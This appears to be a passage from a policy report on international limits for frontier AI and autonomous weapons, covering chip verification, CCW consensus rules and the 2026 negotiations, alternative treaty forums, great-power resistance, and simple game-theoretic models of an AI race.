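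The limits on research are the most controversial part of the draft. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues think monitoring everyone's computer would be wrong even if it were possible, so they try to stop the algorithms from improving. But new ideas can't be detected the way data centers can, so governments would have to verify this part of the agreement through intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the necessary skills.

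Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks: their plan would give up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead, could expose secrets, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They believe the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but concede that the political will did not exist. A government that considers superintelligence a remote danger would find the plan wildly disproportionate, while one that shares MIRI's view might reasonably accept sacrifices that no arms treaty has required. Verification cannot resolve that disagreement, because the two governments want protection from different things.

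### The limits of counting chips

Hidden stocks of chips are the most immediate difficulty. Of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. At 32,000 chips each, a million would be enough for 31 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

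A registry of new chips would reduce this problem over time, because hidden chips would wear out and be hard to replace. Scher and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their shrinking share of the total.

Smugglers could add to the hidden stock of chips. Developers might also avoid the rules legally by renting computing power in a country that had not joined the agreement, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Tracking every chip would not prevent this unless the agreement also applied to the customers who used the chips. Export controls could keep new chips away from countries outside the agreement, but those countries may already have enough.

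Training across many sites would undermine satellite monitoring. Chips in a large training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so developers have tended to put them in one building. New methods need less communication, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are still far from the frontier, as the largest version of Llama 3.1 has about 40 times as many parameters. If the methods improve, however, a developer could divide 32,000 chips among 40 sites that each draw less than a megawatt. These chips probably could not be found by satellite, though they could still be found through a good registry.

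Limits on training also have little effect on models that already exist. Eleven chips can hold the largest Llama 3.1, and they would draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. A company would need many more to serve millions of customers, but a small group planning a cyberattack would not. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before it produces a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once such a model exists, they say, governments would also need to control its use, which would require much more invasive monitoring.

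Even a perfect count of chips could not show what a model was for. Autonomous weapons could go completely undetected, because the software for a drone that recognises tanks may need far less computation than a frontier model. An agreement on training compute would therefore not also serve as an agreement on autonomous weapons.

Compute also does not measure safety. Inspectors might confirm that a developer followed the rules by staying under the limit and running every required test, but Baker and colleagues caution that someone still has to establish whether the rules address the danger. A model that passed could have a harmful ability that the tests missed, and a much larger model might pose little risk.

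## Consensus rules and the choice of forum

The CCW makes every decision by consensus, from adopting a treaty to setting a meeting's agenda. In 2026 most parties wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, but under consensus they ended up with a mandate that commits no party to such rules. Governments planning an agreement on frontier AI could choose a forum that decides by vote, but that choice would also affect which countries take part.

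### What consensus requires

A 2022 report by Human Rights Watch quotes a UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". The chair asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the decision stands without a vote. Unanimity is more demanding because every state has to vote in favour. Under consensus, a state that dislikes a text can put its reservations on the record and let it pass. Objectors can be outvoted under majority voting, though treaty conferences that vote often require a two-thirds majority on matters of substance.

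The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, but a state's silence does not mean that it supported the report. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) was subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

To see how hard consensus is to reach among 128 parties, suppose that each accepts a text with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept is

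0.99^128 ≈ 0.28

Under a consensus rule with 128 states, almost three texts in four would fail even if each state were nearly certain to accept. If each state's probability of accepting were 0.8, all 128 would accept about once in 2.5 trillion attempts. The same text would pass more than 99.9% of the time under a two-thirds rule, which requires 86 votes.

States do not decide independently. The EU's 27 members coordinate their positions, and many governments will drop a minor objection rather than hold up a conference alone. Consensus is therefore easier to reach than the calculation suggests, unless a few states are determined to object. Suppose 126 parties are certain to accept and the other two each accept with probability 0.1. The chance of consensus is 1% if those two decide separately and 10% if they always act together. Both figures would be the same with eight certain supporters instead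 of 126, so recruiting more supporters does not help.

The calculation also treats the text as fixed. Negotiators usually revise it until no one objects, so a consensus body often does produce a text, but only one that its most reluctant member can tolerate.

This veto lets one state stop the others from using the convention to bind themselves. No state needs it to avoid new obligations, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Consensus still has advantages, since military powers are more likely to join a treaty that they helped to write. The ban on blinding lasers came about this way. But *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has gone from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible". Under such a requirement, any party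 can withhold agreement to gain leverage on another matter.

### The September session

Before the GGE finished its work, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership.

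The draft they supported did not survive the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Washington Post, says US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it, off camera and without civil society observers in the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries. They removed:

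- the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Human Rights Watch, also cited by IANS, adds that the final report dropped explainability and traceability, which would help investigators work out why a weapon chose a target and who was responsible. The report also dropped references to design and development. It narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights law that governs police use of force.

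The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, and neither government responded to its questions. It is easier to establish what was deleted than who insisted on each deletion.

The report still states that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it still restricts systems that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict. It also contains a definition, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations. The text weakened even as support grew, as one would expect if the outcome depends on the most reluctant parties.

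### The November conference

The next dispute was about who could speak. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings, on explosive remnants of war and on mines, ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", with the whole observer segment to stop if any party complained of a breach. Russia's target was the EU, an observer since 1995, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States, which sided with Russia on much of the weapons text, also objected to the conditions.

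Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference when it opened on 16 November. It had used the same tactic in March 2022, when the GGE lost two of its five days to a similar dispute. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the IAEA, who says the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates met informally all week. Many other international bodies would have settled the dispute with a majority vote on procedure.

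Ninety-eight states were open to a binding protocol. In October, 163 had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal in Geneva was to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year, Bot Mutiny reports. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

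Løvold followed the wording as it changed:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|--|--|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
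| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If so, no concession on what to call the proposed instrument would have secured Russia's agreement.

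Russia did most of the visible blocking, but other governments may have welcomed it. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats say that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Under consensus rules, other opponents can stay quiet as long as one government keeps objecting. The record does not show how many of these governments would have blocked the rules themselves if Russia had given way.

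Even some supporters of an agreement wanted less than a full treaty. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. The GGE's mandate was about to expire, so a failure to agree could have ended the CCW's work on autonomous weapons. Governments that wanted no new rules had little to lose from that outcome, which gave them a further advantage in bargaining.

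This probably surprised few people. In 2025, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had called it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

A two-thirds rule might well have produced a different result. Two-thirds of the CCW's members is 86 votes, and the 98 states open to a protocol would have exceeded that if nearly all of them are CCW parties. Some of these states might have hesitated to outvote the United States, though, and a vote could not have made the United States or Russia accept the protocol.

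### Progress or delay

The new mandate runs through 2027 and 2028, when the government experts are to report back. Earlier mandates give some support to the UN disarmament chief's view that it was a significant achievement. In 2021 the parties told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they want an instrument. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warned before the conference against a "ban or bust" standard of success, which can hide points on which states already agree.

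Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome cast doubt on the negotiating framework itself.

The critics have the better case on procedure. The verb "elaborate" was already in use in 2021, and any party that refused the word "protocol" in 2026 can refuse it again in 2028. The two extra years may still be useful if they produce a detailed draft that supporters could take to another forum. Rauf expects any decision to leave the CCW to depend on what the talks achieve by 2028 and on whether the majority is willing to move. Others would start sooner. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare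 a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

### Treaties made outside the convention

Canada began the landmine process with a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, a few months after the CCW had adopted restrictions that fell well short of a ban. It invited only states that had endorsed a declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Meetings followed in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. States could only observe the final negotiations in Oslo unless they signed another declaration committing them to the ban and the deadline.

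Negotiators in Oslo could change the draft mine ban by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception that would let it keep mines in Korea, and campaigners lobbied against the exception. In a consensus forum, the United States could have blocked any treaty that lacked one. Instead it had to persuade other states, and when it failed, it did not sign. The ban was stronger as a result, but it covered one fewer major military power.

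Norway followed the same model for cluster munitions. When the CCW's 2006 review conference declined to negotiate on them, Norway announced its own process on the last day. Forty-six states endorsed the goal in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. A core group of governments wrote the drafts and added suggestions after each conference. This avoided the UN practice of putting every disputed option into the text in square brackets. Such brackets had filled the CCW's proposal by the Thursday evening in November 2026.

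Human Rights Watch credits both successes to a common purpose, voting rules, firm deadlines and wide participation. The effect of the voting rules is hard to judge because neither conference had to vote. The possibility of a vote may have discouraged obstruction, but the pledge required for entry had already excluded the governments most likely to obstruct. A coalition on autonomous weapons would have to write such a pledge first, and its prospective members still disagree about what to prohibit.

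### A mandate from the General Assembly

The General Assembly can also open treaty negotiations by majority vote. In 2016, 123 states voted to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The conference met in New York for one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July, and adopted the treaty with one vote against and one abstention. Under a consensus rule, the single vote against would have blocked it. The nuclear-armed states did not take part, and none has joined the treaty.

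The Assembly has repeatedly voted on autonomous weapons despite objections. Its first resolution, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and the second, a year later, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, 40 more than the 123 that voted to convene the nuclear conference, but the 2026 vote did not launch treaty negotiations. Governments may be less willing to vote for negotiations that the United States and Russia oppose.

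The UN General Assembly is a more familiar setting than a process run by a few governments. Every UN member may attend, but the Assembly cannot make them do so. In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI, a three-day exchange in Geneva that the Assembly had requested. Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend.

### A treaty among a few

Governments can also begin with the states that matter most and invite the rest later. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated the 1963 nuclear test ban among themselves, and more than 100 other states have since joined. France and China never joined and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

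In negotiations among a small group of leading states, each state has a veto, as in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but there are far fewer of them and each has something to gain from restraining the others. For frontier AI, the obvious group is the United States and China, perhaps with a few countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment. Other states would have little say over rules that affected them, and might reasonably suspect the group of protecting its own position.

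| Route | Who can stop a text | Likely gap in membership |
|--|--|--|
| CCW | Any party | Few at adoption; reluctant states can decline the protocol |
| Process outside the UN | More than a third of participants | States that reject the goal |
| General Assembly conference | More than a third of those voting | States that stay away |
| Treaty among a few | Any negotiator | Everyone else, at least at first |

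A forum can also apply different rules to different decisions. Negotiators on frontier AI could settle agendas, speaking rights and the choice of a chair by majority vote, and still seek consensus on the treaty itself. In Geneva in November, this would have prevented the conference's fight over the EU, though it would not have produced a treaty.

### Who joins and how much they give up

A treaty's effect depends on its members' share of the activity it restricts, how much they give up, and whether outsiders change their behaviour. If s is the members' share, d the fraction of their activity that they give up, and g the fraction that outsiders give up because of the treaty, the total reduction is

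s × d + (1 − s) × g

A treaty with fewer members can eliminate more of a weapon if its terms are stricter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a consensus treaty covers states that hold 90% of the world's stock of a weapon, but they agree to give up only a tenth of it. If other states do nothing, the world's stock falls by 9%. A treaty made in another forum might cover states that hold 40% of the stock, ban the weapon completely and lead other states to give up a tenth of theirs. The world's stock would then fall by 46%.

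A treaty without the United States and China would cover very little frontier AI development, because their companies build most of the leading models. Its members could promise to give up frontier development entirely and change almost nothing. Supporters of such a treaty would have to rely on its effect on outsiders.

With weapons, that effect comes largely from stigma, and the evidence for it is mixed. Just Security (2023) noted that the United States, which is outside the cluster munition treaty, had used the weapons in only one attack since 2003, in Yemen. NATO states had also refused Ukraine's requests for them. But less than two months after the article appeared, Washington agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions, as stigma had much less effect once the weapons were badly needed.

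Stigma would be weaker still for frontier models. Cluster munitions have no civilian use, and survivors could tell diplomats what the weapons had done to them. People use frontier models every day to write letters and fix software, and a government that refused to sign a treaty against developing them could say it was protecting a popular industry. Stigma is more likely to support a narrower rule against a particular use, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, because few people would lose anything by obeying it.

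A treaty without the leading AI powers could still affect frontier development if its members control access to a large market. The EU is home to few frontier developers, yet most of the major Western ones signed its code of practice. Rules made by customers can affect how developers test and release their models, but market access gives the EU little influence over a model that a company uses only in-house or that a foreign army trains for itself.

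Members might also control something that developers need. If the Netherlands and South Korea joined a treaty, its members could restrict the supply of chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory, which could slow training in countries that had not signed. The members would have to accept lost sales and probably retaliation. Both countries also depend on the United States for their defence, and South Korea was among the governments that reportedly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November, when much less of its economy was at stake.

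## Why leading powers resist binding limits

Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, says only about a dozen governments oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The campaign counts 130 in favour. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, and some of their reasons would come up again in talks on frontier AI.

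### The argument against a treaty

These governments stress different points, but put together their case runs as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons give an army a military advantage.
2. Rivals would break a treaty or refuse to join it.
3. The law of armed conflict already covers these weapons.
4. Autonomous weapons can spare civilians by striking more precisely.
5. A binding treaty would therefore cost more than it achieved.

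| State | Main arguments | Position in 2026 |
|--|--|--|
| United States | Existing law, civilian lives, cheating | Proposed five years of talks on non-binding rules |
| Russia | Existing law, its own military priorities | Announced no position before November, then refused to "negotiate" |
| Israel | Existing law, civilian lives | Opposed talks on binding rules |
| India | Definitions first, no wider technology gap | Among the states resisting binding talks in March |
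| China | A ban, but on a narrow class of weapons | Supported or was willing to accept a new protocol |

### Military advantage and cheating

Russia has been the most candid about its military priorities. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". The United States has been almost as direct. Hiebert notes that it vows to dominate autonomous weapons in its 2025 National Security Strategy, and a Pentagon memo of January 2026 calls for removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI.

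The war in Ukraine shows why armies want autonomous weapons. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself still works after the link fails. Autonomy could also let one soldier send out many drones at once.

India has worried about falling behind, and its diplomats said at the early expert meetings that new controls should not widen the technology gap between states. Events in Focus (2026) lists India with Russia, Israel, the United States, Australia and South Korea as states that have consistently blocked negotiations on a binding treaty.

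A leading power's advantage in autonomous weapons may not last, because rivals can copy a cheap drone and its software. A country that relies on expensive ships and aircraft could end up worse off once everyone has autonomous drones, so a great power might want a treaty limiting them for selfish reasons. But a general who expects a war soon will probably care more about having the advantage over the next few years.

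The American worry about cheating, as Breaking Defense (2023) summarised it, is that a treaty would disadvantage only the countries that complied. The CCW already partly addresses this in Article 7, under which a state at war owes the duties in a protocol only to opponents that also accept it. If Russia stayed out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, the protocol would not stop an American commander from using them against Russian forces.

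That helps with limits on use but not with a ban on possession, since an army cannot build an arsenal on the day a war starts. It also does nothing about a member that cheats in secret, and a state that discovered the cheating could not leave quickly. Withdrawal from the convention takes a year, and a state at war when the year ends remains bound until the fighting is over.

### Existing law and civilian lives

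The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel consider existing humanitarian law sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. The Red Cross says the law does not adequately address the specific risks of these weapons.

The American view dates back to at least 2017, when the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* called the law of war a "robust and coherent system of regulation" and said a working definition was unnecessary. By 2024 the United States had conceded that states had different outcomes in mind partly because they disagreed about which weapons they were discussing.

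In November 2026, Russia's delegation reportedly could not agree to negotiate even a text that would mainly codify existing law. If that law were already clear, states should lose little by writing it down. A government can reasonably be cautious about doing so, because a detailed rule settles questions that a general principle leaves to each army's own lawyers. But a government that gives this reason is admitting that a treaty would add something to existing law.

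The United States raised two further objections in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards describes. The first was that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratified it. This is true of every CCW protocol, including the ban on blinding lasers, which the United States accepted. The second was that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than treaties as technology changes. This objection is stronger, although governments can also abandon non-binding rules faster.

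The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting other countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 5 June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. That put the deadline at 3 September, about when the GGE was holding its last session. Edwards's mid-November account of the American position does not mention a new version. American diplomats were therefore arguing that existing rules were adequate while their government was revising some of them.

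The working paper also says that autonomy can "reduce the risks to civilians", and Israel has made similar arguments in the GGE. This is plausible for some weapons. For example, a missile that recognises a radar is less likely to hit a nearby house. But total harm also depends on how many attacks an army carries out. If autonomy cuts civilian deaths from two per strike to one, but the army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, deaths rise from 200 to 300.

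According to the United States, nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. That is a good argument against banning all of them, but the two-tier approach would ban only some, and a precise weapon under human control could stay legal. A carefully drafted treaty could therefore preserve the possible benefit to civilians, which makes that benefit a poor reason to refuse to draft one.

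Military advantage remains the most convincing explanation for the resistance. It would explain why the United States prefers guidelines it can change and why Russia resisted negotiating even about existing law. But the two governments behaved differently. Bot Mutiny reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was filibustering, while the Americans sought a statement everyone could accept. Non-binding rules might satisfy the United States, but there is less sign that Russia wants any rules.

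### China's narrow ban

In 2018, China called for a protocol against the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined very narrowly. In 2022, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described in much the same way, while allowing "acceptable" ones that stay under human control.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, China was among the states that supported a new protocol in November 2026 or were willing to accept one. Its stated position was closer to the majority's than those of several American allies. Meanwhile, its army is buying the technology. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found work on AI that could identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

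China may sincerely want to ban weapons that nobody can control while keeping the others, or it may find it convenient to support a ban that would not require it to give anything up. November's conference did not show which is true, because Russia kept objecting and China never had to choose between a protocol and a weapon its army wanted.

### The same arguments applied to frontier AI

In a September speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua published in Global Times. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports that he also warned the world that month not to "kill the golden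 goose".

Economic interests give leading powers a stronger reason to keep their advantage in AI than they had with autonomous weapons. A limit on autonomous drones mainly affects armies and their suppliers, while a limit on training frontier models would also affect software companies, their investors and perhaps a large part of future economic growth. Even governments that want more oversight want to compete. French President Emmanuel Macron has said that countries must be able to audit AI models, but also that France intends to take part in the race to build them.

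American policy reflects this resistance to binding limits. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A national security memorandum that Trump signed three days later directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

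The claim that existing law is sufficient applies less well to advanced AI than to autonomous weapons, because no body of international law governs what companies may train in the way that humanitarian law governs what armies may attack. Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" is instead that other countries should not control an American industry. An agreement under which each government licensed its own companies would partly meet that objection, but an international licensing body would not.

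The fear that rivals will cheat does apply to advanced AI, although a large training run is harder to hide than a change to a drone's software. The benefits claimed for AI are advances in medicine and science, rather than the precision claimed for autonomous weapons. Delaying a model that could help find a drug does real harm, which grows with the length of the delay. As with weapons, this is a better argument against stopping development than against testing models for a few extreme dangers.

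Trump's tone changed somewhat in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, as delegates in Geneva were arguing over the word "negotiate", he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails he has in mind are light or voluntary.

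China has put more effort into international institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Its planned headquarters are in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, a role that falls well short of the power to stop a Chinese company from training a model.

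China has binding AI rules at home, but they leave the government in control. For example, companies must register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. China's record on autonomous weapons is a reason to ask what its AI proposals would require of China itself, and the same question applies to any American proposal.

### Many drones, few frontier models

A small attack drone can cost a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine builds millions of drones a year. China dominates the supply of small commercial drones and many of their parts, but other countries can make motors, cameras and simple processors. Smaller armies and militias could still get autonomous drones even if the great powers agreed to limits.

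Frontier AI is far more concentrated. According to the UN scientific panel's first report, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. The two countries could therefore restrain most large-scale training without waiting for 126 others. If each gave up half of its share, the total would fall by 45% even if no other country acted.

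The concentration of computing power also makes a single country's refusal much more damaging to an AI treaty than to one on drones. If the United States stayed out, the world's AI computing power would fall by only 25% even if every other country shut down all its machines. China's share is smaller, but its refusal could be just as decisive, because the United States is unlikely to slow its own companies while a Chinese rival catches up. A drone treaty without Russia could still keep autonomous drones out of dozens of armies, although Ukraine might then be reluctant to join.

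The United States has already organised many of the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. The Netherlands had joined, and Taiwan had endorsed the principles separately. A similar group could in theory enforce limits on frontier training, but only if the United States wanted such limits.

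Better algorithms and published model weights may erode this concentration, and an agreement between two governments would then cover less and less of the danger. That is a reason to negotiate early, but a country with a large lead may see the time before this happens as its best chance to extend that lead.

### When great powers gave up weapons they valued

Military value has not always stopped great powers from accepting limits. In three cases they restricted weapons that mattered a great deal to them:

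| Treaty | What they gave up | Why they could accept it | How it ended |
|--|--|--|--|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships above a fixed tonnage for each of five navies | A building race was straining their budgets | Japan left in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences beyond two sites each, later one | Better defences would have led the other side to build more missiles | The United States left in 2002 |
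| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Each removed a threat the other feared, under inspection | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

Each treaty had few members, and each member received concessions from its rivals in return for accepting limits. The members could count the ships, missile sites or missiles they had limited, and they did not have to trust a rival's promise about how it would use something it already owned. They also kept other powerful weapons.

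Some of these conditions could hold for frontier AI, which also has few leading countries and depends on chips that inspectors can count. The hardest part might be agreeing on each side's share. The naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japanese nationalists resented it from the start. If the United States and China froze their computing power at present levels, China would have one fifth as much as the United States. Equal limits would be easier for China to defend at home, but the United States would have to give up most of its lead.

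A government that limited frontier models would also be asking its companies to give up income those models could earn in future, whereas limits on battleships saved governments money every year. Limiting only a few dangerous uses or capabilities would cost much less than limiting training as a whole.

Countries outside a treaty can weaken it even when its members value it. When the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, it complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. China would have to be a founding member of an agreement on frontier AI, as Trump's condition for guardrails in November suggests. A limit that bound both countries equally might meet that condition, but China would be accepting it while trailing the United States.

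## Humanitarian harm and shared catastrophic risk as reasons to cooperate

A government may support a treaty because a technology harms people elsewhere, or because it endangers the government's own country. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have relied mainly on the harm to civilians in other countries' wars. Advocates of limits on frontier AI more often argue that a catastrophe would also harm the country that caused it. If they are right and leaders believe them, the United States and China have a selfish reason to accept limits, which was largely missing from the weapons talks.

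### Who bears the harm

An army that uses autonomous weapons abroad will rarely hit its own country's citizens, so its government will limit such weapons only out of conscience, respect for the law, or pressure from voters and allies. The campaign against landmines relied on these motives and persuaded more than 100 governments to ban the weapons, but not those of the United States, Russia or China.

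Suppose a government gives harm to foreigners one hundredth of the weight it gives to harm to its own people. If a weapon is worth 10 units to that government, the harm abroad has to exceed 1,000 units before it will give the weapon up, whereas harm at home would only have to exceed 10. Campaigners can try to raise the weight the government gives to harm abroad, or make owning the weapon embarrassing enough to reduce its value.

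The two motives overlap. Autonomous weapons could start a war by accident or reach terrorists, which would endanger the countries that built them. Some uses of frontier AI, such as tracking dissidents, mainly hurt people their government is willing to hurt. The argument from shared risk applies best to a few extreme dangers, such as an engineered virus that crosses borders or an AI system that nobody can stop.

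### A model with two states

Imagine two states that each choose either to race or to hold back. A state that races alone gains an advantage A, and the other state loses A. If both race, the advantages cancel out. One racer brings about a catastrophe with probability p and two racers with probability q, which is at least as high. The catastrophe costs each state L. The outcomes are then:

- If both hold back, each gets 0.
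- If one races, it gets A − pL and the other gets −A − pL.
- If both race, each gets −qL.

When its rival holds back, a state is better off holding back too if pL is greater than A. When its rival races, it is better off racing if A is greater than (q − p)L, because holding back would remove only the extra risk that a second racer adds. The table shows what one state can expect when A is 10.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
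|--|--|--|--|--|
| p = 0.20, q = 0.25, L = 100 | 0 | −10 | −30 | −25 |
| p = 0.05, q = 0.06, L = 100 | 0 | 5 | −15 | −6 |
| L = 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

With the high probabilities in the top row, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is one. Neither state gains by cheating on an agreement to hold back, so the agreement doesn't need punishments, but each state must be confident that the other will comply. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above one third. If A were 15 instead of 10, that probability would have to be above two thirds.

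With the low probabilities in the middle row, a state does better to race whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement has to make cheating worse for a state than complying. Suppose a state that catches its rival cheating resumes racing early enough to cancel the rival's lead. The cheater then gets −6 if caught and 5 if not, so cheating is worse on average than complying once the chance of detection exceeds 5/11, or about 45%.

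If the catastrophe would not harm the deciding states, as in the bottom row, they are no better off if they all hold back than if they all race. The United States and Russia are close to this position if they think autonomous weapons mainly endanger foreign civilians. They might still want a treaty to save money, as the naval powers did in 1922, but drones are cheap, so they have little reason to.

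### When a shared catastrophe fails to deter

Some models of an AI race are bleaker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit everyone has no effect on the choice to race, because it appears in every player's calculation and cancels out. The same is true in the two-state model if the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no risk. A state then faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it races, so it may as well compete for the advantage. But if the rival might hold back, the catastrophe does affect the choice, because a state that races alone would create the risk by itself.

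*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula has no term for catastrophe, so it cannot show that fear of a catastrophe would fail to stop a race. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. Leaders often do give more weight to dangers they expect to face in office.

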